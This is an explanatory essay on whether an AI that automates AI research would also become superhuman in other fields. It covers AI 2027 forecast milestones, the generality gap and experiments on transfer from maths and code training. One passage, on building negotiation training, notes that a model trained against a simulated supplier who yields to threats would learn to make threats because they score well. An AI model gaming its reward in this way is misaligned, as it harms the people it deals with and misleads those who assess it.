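# Would AI that automates AI research also surpass humans in every other cognitive field?

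## The claim that skill at AI research carries over to everything else

AI research, often called "AI R&D", is the work of making AI systems more capable by choosing experiments, coding and running them, and interpreting the results. AI companies are giving their systems a growing share of this work, and some observers expect the systems to take over all of it within a few years. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He relies partly on a test in which Anthropic has its models speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

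An AI that did all of AI research better than any person would be superhuman at one kind of work. Whether it would also surpass people at medicine, diplomacy, teaching or running a company is a separate question, which anyone forecasting very fast AI progress needs to answer.

One such forecast is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows AI from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, then to a researcher vastly better than any human, and finally to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The argument for the last step depends on transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many of the skills of an AI that is extremely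 good at AI research to carry over to other fields. They conclude that it would need only a modest further gain in capability to become good at everything, particularly if it trains in environments designed to teach general skills.

The generality gap is the extra capability that such an AI still needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it is about half the size of the previous step. In their simulation, the median time from the vastly superhuman researcher to ASI is about two months.

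### How a model acquires a skill

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each prediction the training program slightly adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment more likely. Predicting a pharmacology textbook well takes some knowledge of pharmacology, and predicting a lease takes some knowledge of property law, so pretraining gives the model very broad knowledge but much less practice at using it to complete tasks.

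In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task, often many thousands of times, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. A training environment is a set of such tasks, together with the tools the model may use and an automatic way of scoring. The verifier decides whether an attempt succeeded, and can be a program, another model or a person. For a coding task, the environment might include a piece of software with a known fault, a terminal in which the model can edit and run the code, and a suite of tests that serves as the verifier. The tests run in seconds and cost almost nothing, which is a large part of why models have become so good at code. Clark similarly argues that AI may be unusually well suited to designing kernels, the low-level programs that map a model's arithmetic onto a chip, because a kernel's success is easy to verify.

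Good verifiers get scarcer as tasks get closer to actual research, since checking that code passes its tests is much easier than checking that research contributes to its field. Kokotajlo and Lifland list some environments that might teach research skills, such as replicating a paper, improving on the best published result, predicting an experiment's outcome before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs of the last six months using only knowledge from before then. They concede that reliable correct answers for such tasks are hard to get and that this could be a "huge conceptual blocker".

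A learner is data-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. People are data-efficient. A trainee may become useful after a few dozen cases, while a model trained by reinforcement learning would need thousands of scored attempts. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that data efficiency may depend more on the design of the network and the learning algorithm than on any particular environment. If so, a company could add environments for years and still have a model that needs many attempts to learn a new skill.

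### What the authors said when a reader pressed them

The forecast devotes one sentence to the transfer claim. In an early critique, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a software engineer and startup founder who posts as snewman described the forecast's passage on the final step as a set of guesses. (Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get.) His larger complaint was that the forecast depends on a chain of such guesses, so confidence in the result must be well below confidence in any one of them.

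A commenter under the post wrote that the transfer sentence "struck me as under-argued relative to how important it seems", and that the point is generally little discussed in arguments for an imminent intelligence explosion. snewman records Lifland's reply in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. Lifland agreed that the supplement had not justified the step thoroughly, saying the authors "didn't get around to it", and then gave two arguments.

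His first argument concerns long-horizon agency, which Lifland explains in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* as doing tasks that take many steps and continuing to make progress over a very long run of them. A research project requires this because somebody has to plan it, notice when an approach has stalled, decide how to use the next week of computing time, and change the plan when a result is odd. Lifland argues that an AI that became fully superhuman at long-horizon agency across a diverse range of situations would have learned agency skills that transfer pretty well to other fields.

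The interview also shows why this seemed natural when work on the scenario began. Lifland recalls Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition that AIs were already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, and that developers mainly needed to train that. On this view, pretraining has already given models broad ability, and it hardly matters where they learn agency.

Lifland's second argument is that once AIs have superhuman data efficiency, they can very quickly learn whatever domain knowledge they still lack for a new task.

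The claims that agency carries over and that knowledge comes fast are compatible, but each assumes something that the forecast elsewhere treats as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland give only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, even though those two jobs are much more alike than AI research and most other fields. They give a 55% chance that the coder would fall short because its training environments did not teach the necessary skills, and a 30% chance that closing the gap would require new science, such as data-efficient learning.

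Those numbers also bear on the second argument. If better environments are the most likely route to a superhuman AI researcher, the resulting system may learn no more efficiently than earlier models. It would be well placed to try to invent data-efficient learning, but that would be a further research project and might take a while. A defender of the argument can reply that first-rate research requires learning a lot from a few experiments, so the system must already have some of that efficiency. That seems partly right, but it supports roughly human-level data efficiency more than the superhuman level that Lifland's argument requires.

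Elsewhere in the same thread, Lifland gave another reason to expect AI abilities to advance fairly evenly. Short coding tasks are easy to score, but a coding task that takes a person months has no obvious score for the work done along the way, and its goals are often vague. Training a model to master such long tasks is therefore much the same problem as training it to master short tasks in a field with no clear right answers. Solving the problem for code would help a great deal in solving it for other fields. He also thinks that research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results, is relatively general across fields, "though I agree expertise helps".

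This argument about long tasks is stronger than simply claiming that skill transfers, because it gives a mechanism. It would fail if developers reached months-long coding with a method that works only for code, such as having models write and run tests at every intermediate step. After the exchange, snewman said that one of the main open questions on which his view depended was progress on messy tasks and tasks without easily verifiable rewards.

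### What depends on the step

Unless skill at AI research transfers to other fields, or something else has the same effect, fully automated AI research could end in a narrow system. The AI might find a better network design, then a cheaper way to train, then faster kernels, using each gain to look for the next. It would keep improving at the machine-learning tasks it can measure but stay mediocre at labour law or nursing. That would still be enormously important for the AI industry, but it would not be the scenario in AI 2027. As Lifland retells that scenario in the AXRP interview, superintelligence follows the automation of coding by about a year, AIs then spread through government, and robots build more robots in an "industrial explosion". Those developments require skill at politics, persuasion, logistics and manufacturing.

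Clark also allows for the narrow outcome. The early signs of AI advancing the frontier of science came mainly from mathematics and computer science, and he grants that these fields could be "oddly amenable to AI-driven invention".

Part of the disagreement is over which abilities the term "AI researcher" covers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who joined the thread, expects that a superhuman AI researcher will probably have to be competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If so, little of the generality gap would remain once such an AI existed. But as snewman noted, this also makes a superhuman AI researcher harder to build, so the difficulty may only have shifted to that earlier milestone.

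### Three routes to breadth

An AI that excels at AI research can become good at other things in three ways, one of which is transfer in the strict sense. The claim in *Takeoff Forecast* draws on all three. They are easiest to tell apart in a single example.

A manufacturer's negotiator working on a five-year supply contract, for example, has to read the supplier's draft, work out which clauses the supplier cares about, trade a concession on price for one on late delivery, and keep track of forty open points through six weeks of calls. It may not be clear whether she did this well until year four, when a shipment fails and someone checks the liability clause.

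Skills that the AI already has may carry over to other fields. In pretraining it learned contract law and saw many sample agreements. From doing research it learned to keep a long project in order and to put effort where it helps most. If that is most of what a negotiator does, the AI will negotiate well without being trained for the job. But AI research offers little practice against an opponent. A supplier's lawyer, for example, wants to hide the price at which she would walk away. An AI whose practice all came from machine learning might organise the negotiation very well and still misjudge her.

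In that case AI researchers, human or artificial, can build training for the field. For negotiation, they might write several thousand fictional deals, tell each side privately what every clause is worth to it, have a second model play the supplier, and use a program to add up the value of the signed contract. Greenblatt doubts that the builders need to excel at the field themselves. He points out that human researchers do not have to be superhuman writers to improve a model's creative writing. But they do need a fair way of scoring. If the simulated supplier gives in to threats that would end a real negotiation, training will teach the model to make threats, because they score well. snewman raises the same difficulty about running a business. If AIs are poor judges of a strategic plan, training them to run a company may require human input. He suspects that business planning, legal analysis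 and other fields will each need their own ways of generating data and evaluating outputs, probably with help from experts. AI would then gain skills one field at a time, at a speed that depends partly on those experts.

AI researchers could also change how models learn. With a sufficiently data-efficient method, the AI could learn negotiation roughly as a junior lawyer does, by sitting in on a few dozen deals and hearing what the seniors thought of them. The same method would then work for hospital rosters and trade diplomacy, with no new training environment for either. But the method may take a long time to develop. If getting from coding to research turns out to be a scientific problem, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that human researchers with fixed computing power would need two to fifteen years to solve it. They think decades unlikely, because game-playing AI went from AlphaGo, the program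 that beat the best human Go players, to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero within about ten years. Even with such a method, the AI may have too little data to learn from. Companies keep their negotiations confidential, and even a very capable AI would have to wait four years for the verdict on a liability clause.

Lifland's argument from agency is an argument for carry-over. His argument from data efficiency depends on better learning methods, and the forecast's remark about environments that teach general skills concerns purpose-built training. The three differ a good deal in the time and work they require. Carry-over takes no extra time. Purpose-built training takes engineering work, perhaps separately for every field, though a large population of AI engineers could do much of it in parallel. A better learning method takes a research advance, but should then help in many fields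 at once. Evidence for one is only weak evidence for another. For example, a model that gets better at legal puzzles after training on mathematics is a case of carry-over, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can build a fair test of negotiating to train on.

The opposing view is that skill in a field comes mostly from practice in that field, so an AI improving itself inside a data centre will get better at tasks it can score there but not much better at anything else. On this view, superintelligence in other fields will arrive only as fast as deployed systems can gather experience in the world, no matter how fast AI research goes.

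By the end, readers should be able to estimate the size of the generality gap for themselves and work out how many months or years it adds between automated AI research and superintelligence in every field.

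## Defining the two ends of the gap

The size of the generality gap depends on what a superhuman AI researcher can already do when it arrives and what a superintelligence must be able to do. Forecasters define both differently enough that two people with the same beliefs about AI could estimate very different gaps.

### The skills inside AI research

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. These tasks are easier to compare with other professions when regrouped into coding, running experiments, research taste, evaluation and coordination.

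Coding includes writing prototypes, building datasets, making programs use less memory and tracking down bugs. Owen's interviewees rated prototypes and debugging among the easier tasks to automate, partly because a bug fix is easy to check. All professional programmers share this skill, and so do actuaries and logistics planners when they can turn a problem into a program. Mechanics and doctors debug in a looser sense, by ruling out one cause after another, though a doctor can't repeat a test on a patient as often as a programmer can rerun a failing program.

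Running experiments means allocating computing time, launching training runs, watching the logs, and stepping in when hardware fails. Laboratory scientists and power-station operators do similar work with physical equipment. The interviewees thought that monitoring a run was repetitive and fairly easy to automate. They were less sure about organising very large runs, because many of the details never appear in the text that models learn from.

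Research taste strongly affects how much a team gets done. Before writing their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher with one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast at the first company, with better choice of experiments alone making it 3.25 times as fast. An investor picking start-ups or the head of a drug programme deciding which compounds to drop needs a similar sense of where limited effort will teach them the most. But part of an AI researcher's taste is a feel for which small-scale results will hold up in a large model, which comes from seeing many training runs and doesn't help the investor.

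Evaluation is deciding whether a result is real and whether it matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out. Two of the 25 thought the hard part of ideas was validating them, since a model can easily produce hundreds but must then tell the good from the bad. A PhD student in the study said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn the typical case. Doctors reading a clinical trial, auditors and judges all ask what else could explain a result. Each profession also has its own standard of success, which an AI that automates AI research would have to learn.

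Almost every profession requires people to coordinate by dividing up work, explaining results and getting colleagues to agree on a plan. But AI research may give an AI little practice at this. If a company replaces its researchers with thousands of copies of one model, those copies won't have careers to protect or rival departments to satisfy. Such a system could do all of the company's research without learning to handle a difficult client. It would also have little reason to learn to read facial expressions or to look after the same person for years.

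### From automated coder to superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project revised its milestones eight months after publishing the AI 2027 scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. The table lists the model's definitions beside those in the original forecast.

| Milestone | April 2025 forecast | December 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
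| Coding | Superhuman coder: matches the company's top coder on AI research tasks, at 30 times the speed, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, on 5% of its computing power | Automated coder: as productive alone as the project's human coders would be without AI, on 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the job of the best human AI researcher, at 30 times the speed and with 30 times as many agents | Has the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers, on 1% of the company's computing power, and also qualifies as an automated coder |
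| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Twice as far above a SAR as a SAR is above an automated median researcher, with the same speed and number of copies | Twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median, within the same computing limits as a SAR |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | No such milestone | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
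| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Twice as far above the best professional as the best is above the median, at every cognitive task | The same distance above the best human, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The April definition of the SAR implies far more research labour than the December definition. Under the April definition, a company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 agents, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best researcher, so their raw labour would equal that of 900,000 such researchers. Under the December definition, it would have the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, each as good as its best.

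Neither multiplier gives the AI skills in more fields. If one copy misjudges a negotiation, so will the other 29,999. The extra labour can, however, build training for other fields, so the April version of the SAR would presumably arrive later but close the gap faster. A forecaster who combines the December version's earlier arrival date with the April version's speed in closing the gap will predict superintelligence too soon.

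Some definitions are looser. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that automation of AI research meant systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They had deliberately broadened an earlier definition, which required a system to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Today's models arguably already meet the broader definition.

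The interviews give some evidence that the early milestones lie close together. Seventeen participants described a path in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then works increasingly autonomously until it can make scientific discoveries. One researcher at a leading company said that a really good coding model is "almost already very good at ML R&D". However, only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers sought some of them among people who had published on self-improving AI, so those who find the idea plausible may well be over-represented.

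### How far the automation has got

Models now write most of the code at some AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude generates more code. The 80% is the company's own figure and measures volume, but one changed line in a learning algorithm can matter more than ten thousand lines of routine software.

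Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites two outside tests. In CORE-Bench, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce its findings. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. Both tests involve work with a defined goal. Confirming somebody else's result is a prerequisite for original research, but it takes much less taste.

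The companies have also tried to measure research itself. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Nobody outside the two companies has checked either measure in a way that would show how close the companies are to a SAR.

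Independent evidence on open-ended research is scarce, and the most direct test so far is small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them. They did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

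Two papers are too few to settle much, and the graders may have been strict because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But they also knew the problems better than any outside reviewer would. Because the work was unpublished, the agents were unlikely to have read the answers.

The engineering result is impressive by the standards of a few years ago. Only two of the eight participants in Owen's 2024 interviews expected that within five years agents would implement code and experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. The agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues did roughly that about two years after the interviews.

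For the generality gap, though, the part of AI research that AI can't yet do well matters more, namely judging what to try next and whether it worked. A hospital could use that judgement, but it has little use for skill at speeding up a training run. No existing system has the judgement of a top AI researcher, so nobody can yet observe how broad the abilities of a system that did would be.

### What a superintelligent AI researcher is

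The estimate that the generality gap is about half the size of the previous step starts from a SIAR. To define a SIAR, AI Futures Project needs a scale of ability that continues past the best human. It imagines sampling an unlimited number of researchers from whatever process produced a company's actual staff, as if from parallel Earths. An AI's position on the scale depends on the percentage of those researchers it would outperform. The group converts that percentage into standard deviations (SDs), a measure of distance from the middle of a bell curve, and sets the SIAR threshold as follows, where *s* is the number of SDs above the median:

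*s*(SIAR) − *s*(top researcher) = 2 × [*s*(top researcher) − *s*(median researcher)]

The median researcher is at 0 by definition. In the model, the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 SDs above the median. The SIAR is twice that distance (6.2 SDs) above the top researcher, which puts it at 9.3.

On a bell curve, about one researcher in a thousand is more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. About one in 10²⁰ is more than 9.3 above it, so finding one would require sampling roughly a billion times as many people as have ever lived. No data on real researchers can show what someone at that level would be like.

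The model converts this distance into research taste by assuming that each extra SD multiplies taste by the same factor. With the top researcher at 3.7 times the median, a SIAR would have 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste and nearly 14 times the top researcher's. (The model also caps taste, which would lower these figures somewhat.) Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a similar figure in their earlier forecast by squaring the 3.25 from their survey, which puts a SIAR about 10 times above a SAR. A constant factor may be a fair approximation between the median and the best researcher, but extending it to three times that distance is a guess, and the SIAR's 51-fold advantage could turn out to be 10-fold or 500-fold.

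The formula also covers only one profession, so it can't convert a level of skill at AI research into an equivalent level in another field. An AI could be 9.3 SDs above the median at AI research and still be worse than the median lawyer at negotiating a contract.

### What counts as matching every expert

A TED-AI only has to match top human experts, which is well short of superintelligence, but it has to be broad. To test for this, AI Futures Project imagines dropping the system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system passes if it could then fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with no more than half of the country's AI computing power.

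The restriction to remote work excludes surgery, plumbing and most nursing, which is reasonable for a test of cognitive ability. It also excludes tasks that require thinking face to face with people, such as running a classroom or calming a frightened patient. Forecasters who count these as cognitive will need a larger gap.

The 95% threshold lets a system fail at one job in twenty, but it can still be hard to meet, because fully automating a job requires every ability the job uses. Suppose each job requires ten abilities, and the AI has a 95% chance of having each one, independently of the others. It could then fully automate only about 60% of jobs (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Real abilities aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but weaknesses in a few widely used abilities could still keep an otherwise very capable system far below the threshold.

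The two definitions of ASI also differ in breadth. The April 2025 definition requires an AI to be vastly superhuman at "every cognitive task", so falling short in one field disqualifies it. The December test covers the same 95% of remote jobs as the test for a TED-AI but sets a higher standard. The AI must surpass the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

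That standard depends on which group the median professional is drawn from. In a profession of 1,000, the best person is about 3.1 SDs above the median, so the rule used for a SIAR sets the bar at 9.3 SDs. In a profession of a million, the best person is about 4.75 SDs above the median, and the bar rises to about 14.3 SDs. An AI would have to be much more superhuman at accounting than at some small specialty, just because there are more accountants. To avoid this, AI Futures Project defines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job.

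Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a different threshold in *From AGI to ASI*, comparing an ASI with organisations of people. An ASI must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They specify 2010 technology because otherwise the human team could, in principle, always match an ASI by building one first.

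An AI could satisfy one of these definitions and fail the other. Millions of cooperating copies of a TED-AI might outperform a whole research field, even if no single copy was much better than a top expert. Genewein and colleagues count such a collective as a single ASI, but it would still fall far short of the AI Futures Project's definition. Conversely, an AI that was twice as far above the best chemist as the best chemist is above the median might be too expensive to run in large numbers, and a well-funded field of human chemists might still outperform it. Genewein and colleagues also use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is far below a TED-AI. A forecast of the time from AGI to ASI in their sense therefore covers a much larger increase in capability than the generality gap does.

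### Three months of preparation

Preparation time makes the gap smaller by definition. A large technology company has data centres, engineers and enough money to hire experts in any field. With those resources for three months, a system could buy records of past cases, pay tax advisers to grade its work, build practice tasks and train a new version of itself on them. The test is only whether the system could automate the jobs after preparing, so the time it would spend on this learning doesn't add to the gap.

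Suppose a SAR knows a lot of tax law from its general training but gives poor advice, and would need ten weeks of purpose-built training to match the best advisers. A forecaster who tests the system on its first day will call this a gap and look for a way to close it. Under the December 2025 definition, there is no gap. The forecaster and the AI Futures Project could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the SAR was already a TED-AI.

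The test for a SAR includes no such preparation period. A SAR must be able to do AI research as soon as it joins the project, while a TED-AI needs only to be able to learn everything else within three months. The computing limit is also stricter for a SAR, which must work within a small percentage of one company's computing power, while a TED-AI may use up to half of the country's computing power to do a tenth of the country's remote jobs. Both differences narrow the gap between the two milestones.

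The clause is reasonable because people also train before starting a new job, and a test shouldn't penalise an AI for not knowing a particular firm's filing system. Three months is too short for some kinds of learning, such as finding out how a five-year supply contract turned out or whether a new teaching method improved exam results at the end of the year.

AI companies may not be able to buy all the expertise they need either. A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that AI companies have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI", and gave this as a reason for the labs to sell their models to outside specialists instead of automating everything themselves. A large technology company could hire many of those specialists in three months, but it would still have to work out which ones it needed and what they should check.

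For these reasons, the model's date for TED-AI shouldn't count as separate evidence about breadth. The AI Futures Project describes its translation from AI research ability to general ability as very rough. The date depends on an assumption about how the two are related, which the model doesn't test.

### Whether AI research comes first

All of these definitions allow for a gap of zero, or even for the milestones to arrive in the opposite order. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that automating AI research would take such a broad set of abilities that it might happen after the automation of general labour. Other systems would then already be doing most other jobs by the time a SAR existed, and the only step left would be from expert level to superhuman level.

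Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research requires broad abilities, and they expect those abilities to transfer. But they think AI research will be automated early in practice because AI companies have strong incentives to automate it first and easy access to the relevant data, and because the work requires only cognitive skills. They add that coding has been one of the jobs most susceptible to automation so far.

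These are good reasons to expect early automation, but the first two make it less likely that the resulting system will be broad. If a company reaches a SAR by concentrating its effort and unusually rich data on one job, much of the system's skill may be specific to that job. If AI research instead requires a wide range of general abilities, the system will probably be broad, but those abilities will take longer to develop, which gives AI more time to catch up in other fields. Anyone who predicts both an early SAR and a tiny gap needs to explain how a company would get so much breadth from such focused training.

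Current evidence fits parts of both positions. Coding is being automated rapidly, as Kokotajlo and Lifland would predict, but the failure of agents on the two NeurIPS questions suggests that the rest of the job needs something harder to train. Owen also reports that AI researchers in an earlier large survey gave very different dates for automation but agreed more that AI research is among the harder occupations to automate fully. That supports Erdil and Barnett, although people may tend to think their own profession is especially hard, and the survey is several years old.

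Greenblatt thinks a SAR is probably a lower milestone than a TED-AI, since a TED-AI could also do AI research, at least ignoring cost. Reaching TED-AI from there could require a substantially more capable system, because developers would have to fix every remaining weakness relative to people, including vision.

This fits his expectation that a SAR would already rival the best human experts at nearly everything else. Its remaining weaknesses could be few but very hard to fix, so the number of fields in which it falls short is a poor measure of how much work remains. For example, poor vision might hardly affect an AI that works with code and numbers, but it would be a serious problem for an architect comparing drawings with site photographs or an insurance adjuster estimating damage from a video.

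### What a forecaster has to specify

An estimate of the generality gap has a clear meaning only if the forecaster also answers these questions:

- Does the gap start at an AI that matches the best AI researcher or at one far above that level? A SIAR has a head start that a SAR doesn't.
- How fast is the starting system, how many copies can run, and how much computing power may they use?
- Which tasks does the finished system have to do? "Every cognitive task", "virtually all" and "95% of remote jobs" are different requirements, and the forecaster should say whether vision and face-to-face work count.
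- Does it have to match a top expert, greatly exceed one, or outperform a large organisation of experts? Where the standard is a multiple of the distance between median and best, which population supplies the median?
- Which year's tools may the human competitors use?
- May the system train for new jobs before the test, for how long, and with whose data and expertise? If three months of training is allowed, the forecaster shouldn't add those months to the gap again.
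- How likely is it that other fields will be automated before AI research? That probability belongs in the estimate as a chance that the gap is zero.

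## Checking whether training on maths and code improves other reasoning

Experimenters have no superhuman AI researcher to test, but they can train an existing model on one kind of problem and measure how its scores on others change. They usually choose maths or code because a program can check the answers. Maths and code are also a large part of the technical work in AI research, so these experiments are the nearest thing to controlled evidence on whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields.

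### How a transfer experiment works

The experimenter starts with a base model, the model that the training will build on, and records its scores on tests from several domains. She then trains a copy on problems from one domain, such as maths, and repeats the tests. If the coding score rises from 30% to 35%, maths training raised it by five percentage points.

She needs a control to judge whether five points is a large gain. The most useful one is a second copy that gets the same amount of training directly on coding problems. The five points from transfer would be a quarter of the gain from direct practice if that copy gained 20 points, or five-sixths if it gained six.

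A base model can also lose marks for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as rambling or failing to put its final answer where the scoring program reads it. Almost any reinforcement learning will fix these habits, and the higher scores that result can look like reasoning skill transferred from maths and code.

### The same maths problems, different outcomes

The most encouraging result comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which first tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that excelled at maths had not carried the gains over to other domains. The models that did better elsewhere tended to be trained with reinforcement learning, while the others were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

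To isolate that difference, they took Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained copies of it on about 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever its final answer was correct. Another learned by supervised training, imitating correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Both became much better at maths. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model scored 13.0%, the reinforcement-learning copy 55.7% and the supervised copy 52.0%.

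Outside maths, the two copies performed differently. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while supervised training lowered it to 21.9%. On a test of following simple instructions, the reinforcement-learning copy stayed at about 70%, while the supervised copy fell to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues attributed this to how much each method had changed the model's choice of words. In a resignation email they asked for, reinforcement learning had shifted the ranking of only 14 word fragments, while supervised training had shifted 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm" carried over from solving equations.

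Their summary figure needs more caution. They divide a model's average relative gain on other reasoning tests by its average relative gain on maths, and report 79.6% for the reinforcement-learning copy. But one of the four other tests, a planning test called ACPBench, dominates the average because its score rose sixfold, from 10.7% to 65.4%. Recalculated from the published scores, the figure is about 84% with ACPBench and about 15% without it. A different supervised copy reached 741.5% on the same index, even though its coding and healthcare scores fell, because its maths gain was so small.

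A later experiment suggests that the ACPBench jump was at least partly due to how the team ran the test. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same Qwen model's ACPBench score as 54.3% before training it. After reinforcement learning on 48,000 maths problems from Huan and colleagues' collection, the model scored 66.1%, a much smaller improvement than the earlier one.

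Their other results were mixed. Scores rose from 29.4% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 42.4% to 47.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on instruction-following and from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of using software tools. Huan and colleagues had trained the same base model in nearly the same way without harming its instruction-following.

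Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions, on the maths problems. Its tool-use score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while its science and planning scores fell. Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on many of the tests outside maths. However, Gemma gained only about two points on average across the four maths tests, compared with 12 for Qwen. Because Gemma learned little from the training, it had little to transfer, so its results are weaker evidence about transfer than the number of declining scores might suggest.

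Supervised fine-tuning again did more damage. Gemma's LiveCodeBench score dropped from 30.5% to 8.9% after it learned to imitate a Qwen model's solutions. But some of the reported collapses may reflect limits on answer length rather than lost knowledge. Both supervised models scored zero on a science test that allowed 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and a model trained to reason at great length could easily use them all before answering.

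### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

Maths training may help coding just because the two are similar. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of reasoning. They built training sets of 3,000 problems each in six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, "simulation" (working out what a short program does without running it) and questions about tables. For each domain, they trained separate copies of two older Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and tested every copy on all six domains.

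Maths, code and science scores improved after training on other domains, but logic, simulation and table scores mostly improved only when the model trained on those domains directly. The 32-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern, though its table scores rose modestly after training on other domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen's pretraining data included a lot of maths, code and science, so a little training on almost any domain was enough for the model to use that knowledge. The data included far fewer logic grids, so the model had to learn how to solve them.

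The difference can be large. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers concentrated on maths, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 and 0.5% on Zebra Puzzle, a logic test in which the solver works out who owns which house, pet or drink from a list of clues. A model of the same size that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 34.9% on AIME and 45.2% on Zebra Puzzle. The maths model had never practised the puzzle's answer format, which could explain part of its failure but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

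The pretraining explanation is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because Cheng, Hao and colleagues did not count how often logic puzzles appear in Qwen's pretraining data. Difficulty could also explain some of the pattern. Within maths and code, training on other domains improved results on easier tests much more than on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and several of the logic and simulation tests were among the hardest for the base model. Rarity and difficulty tend to go together, since a model usually does badly on problems that were rare in its training data.

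Harder training problems also made transfer less reliable. Training the smaller model only on difficult maths gave it an AIME score 5.9 points higher than training it on a mixture of easy and hard problems. But its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks, collapsed partway through the run and ended 9.2 points lower than with the mixture. Intensive training in one demanding field can therefore harm performance in another. Training on all six domains together avoided most of this interference, and matched or beat the specialised runs on many tests.

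If the pretraining explanation is right, law and medicine should benefit from training in other fields, because both are well represented in ordinary text. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit. It compared 18 published models with their base models on 16 tests covering maths, code, and knowledge-heavy subjects including law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Those trained on maths, code or both improved substantially in both subjects but lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-heavy tests.

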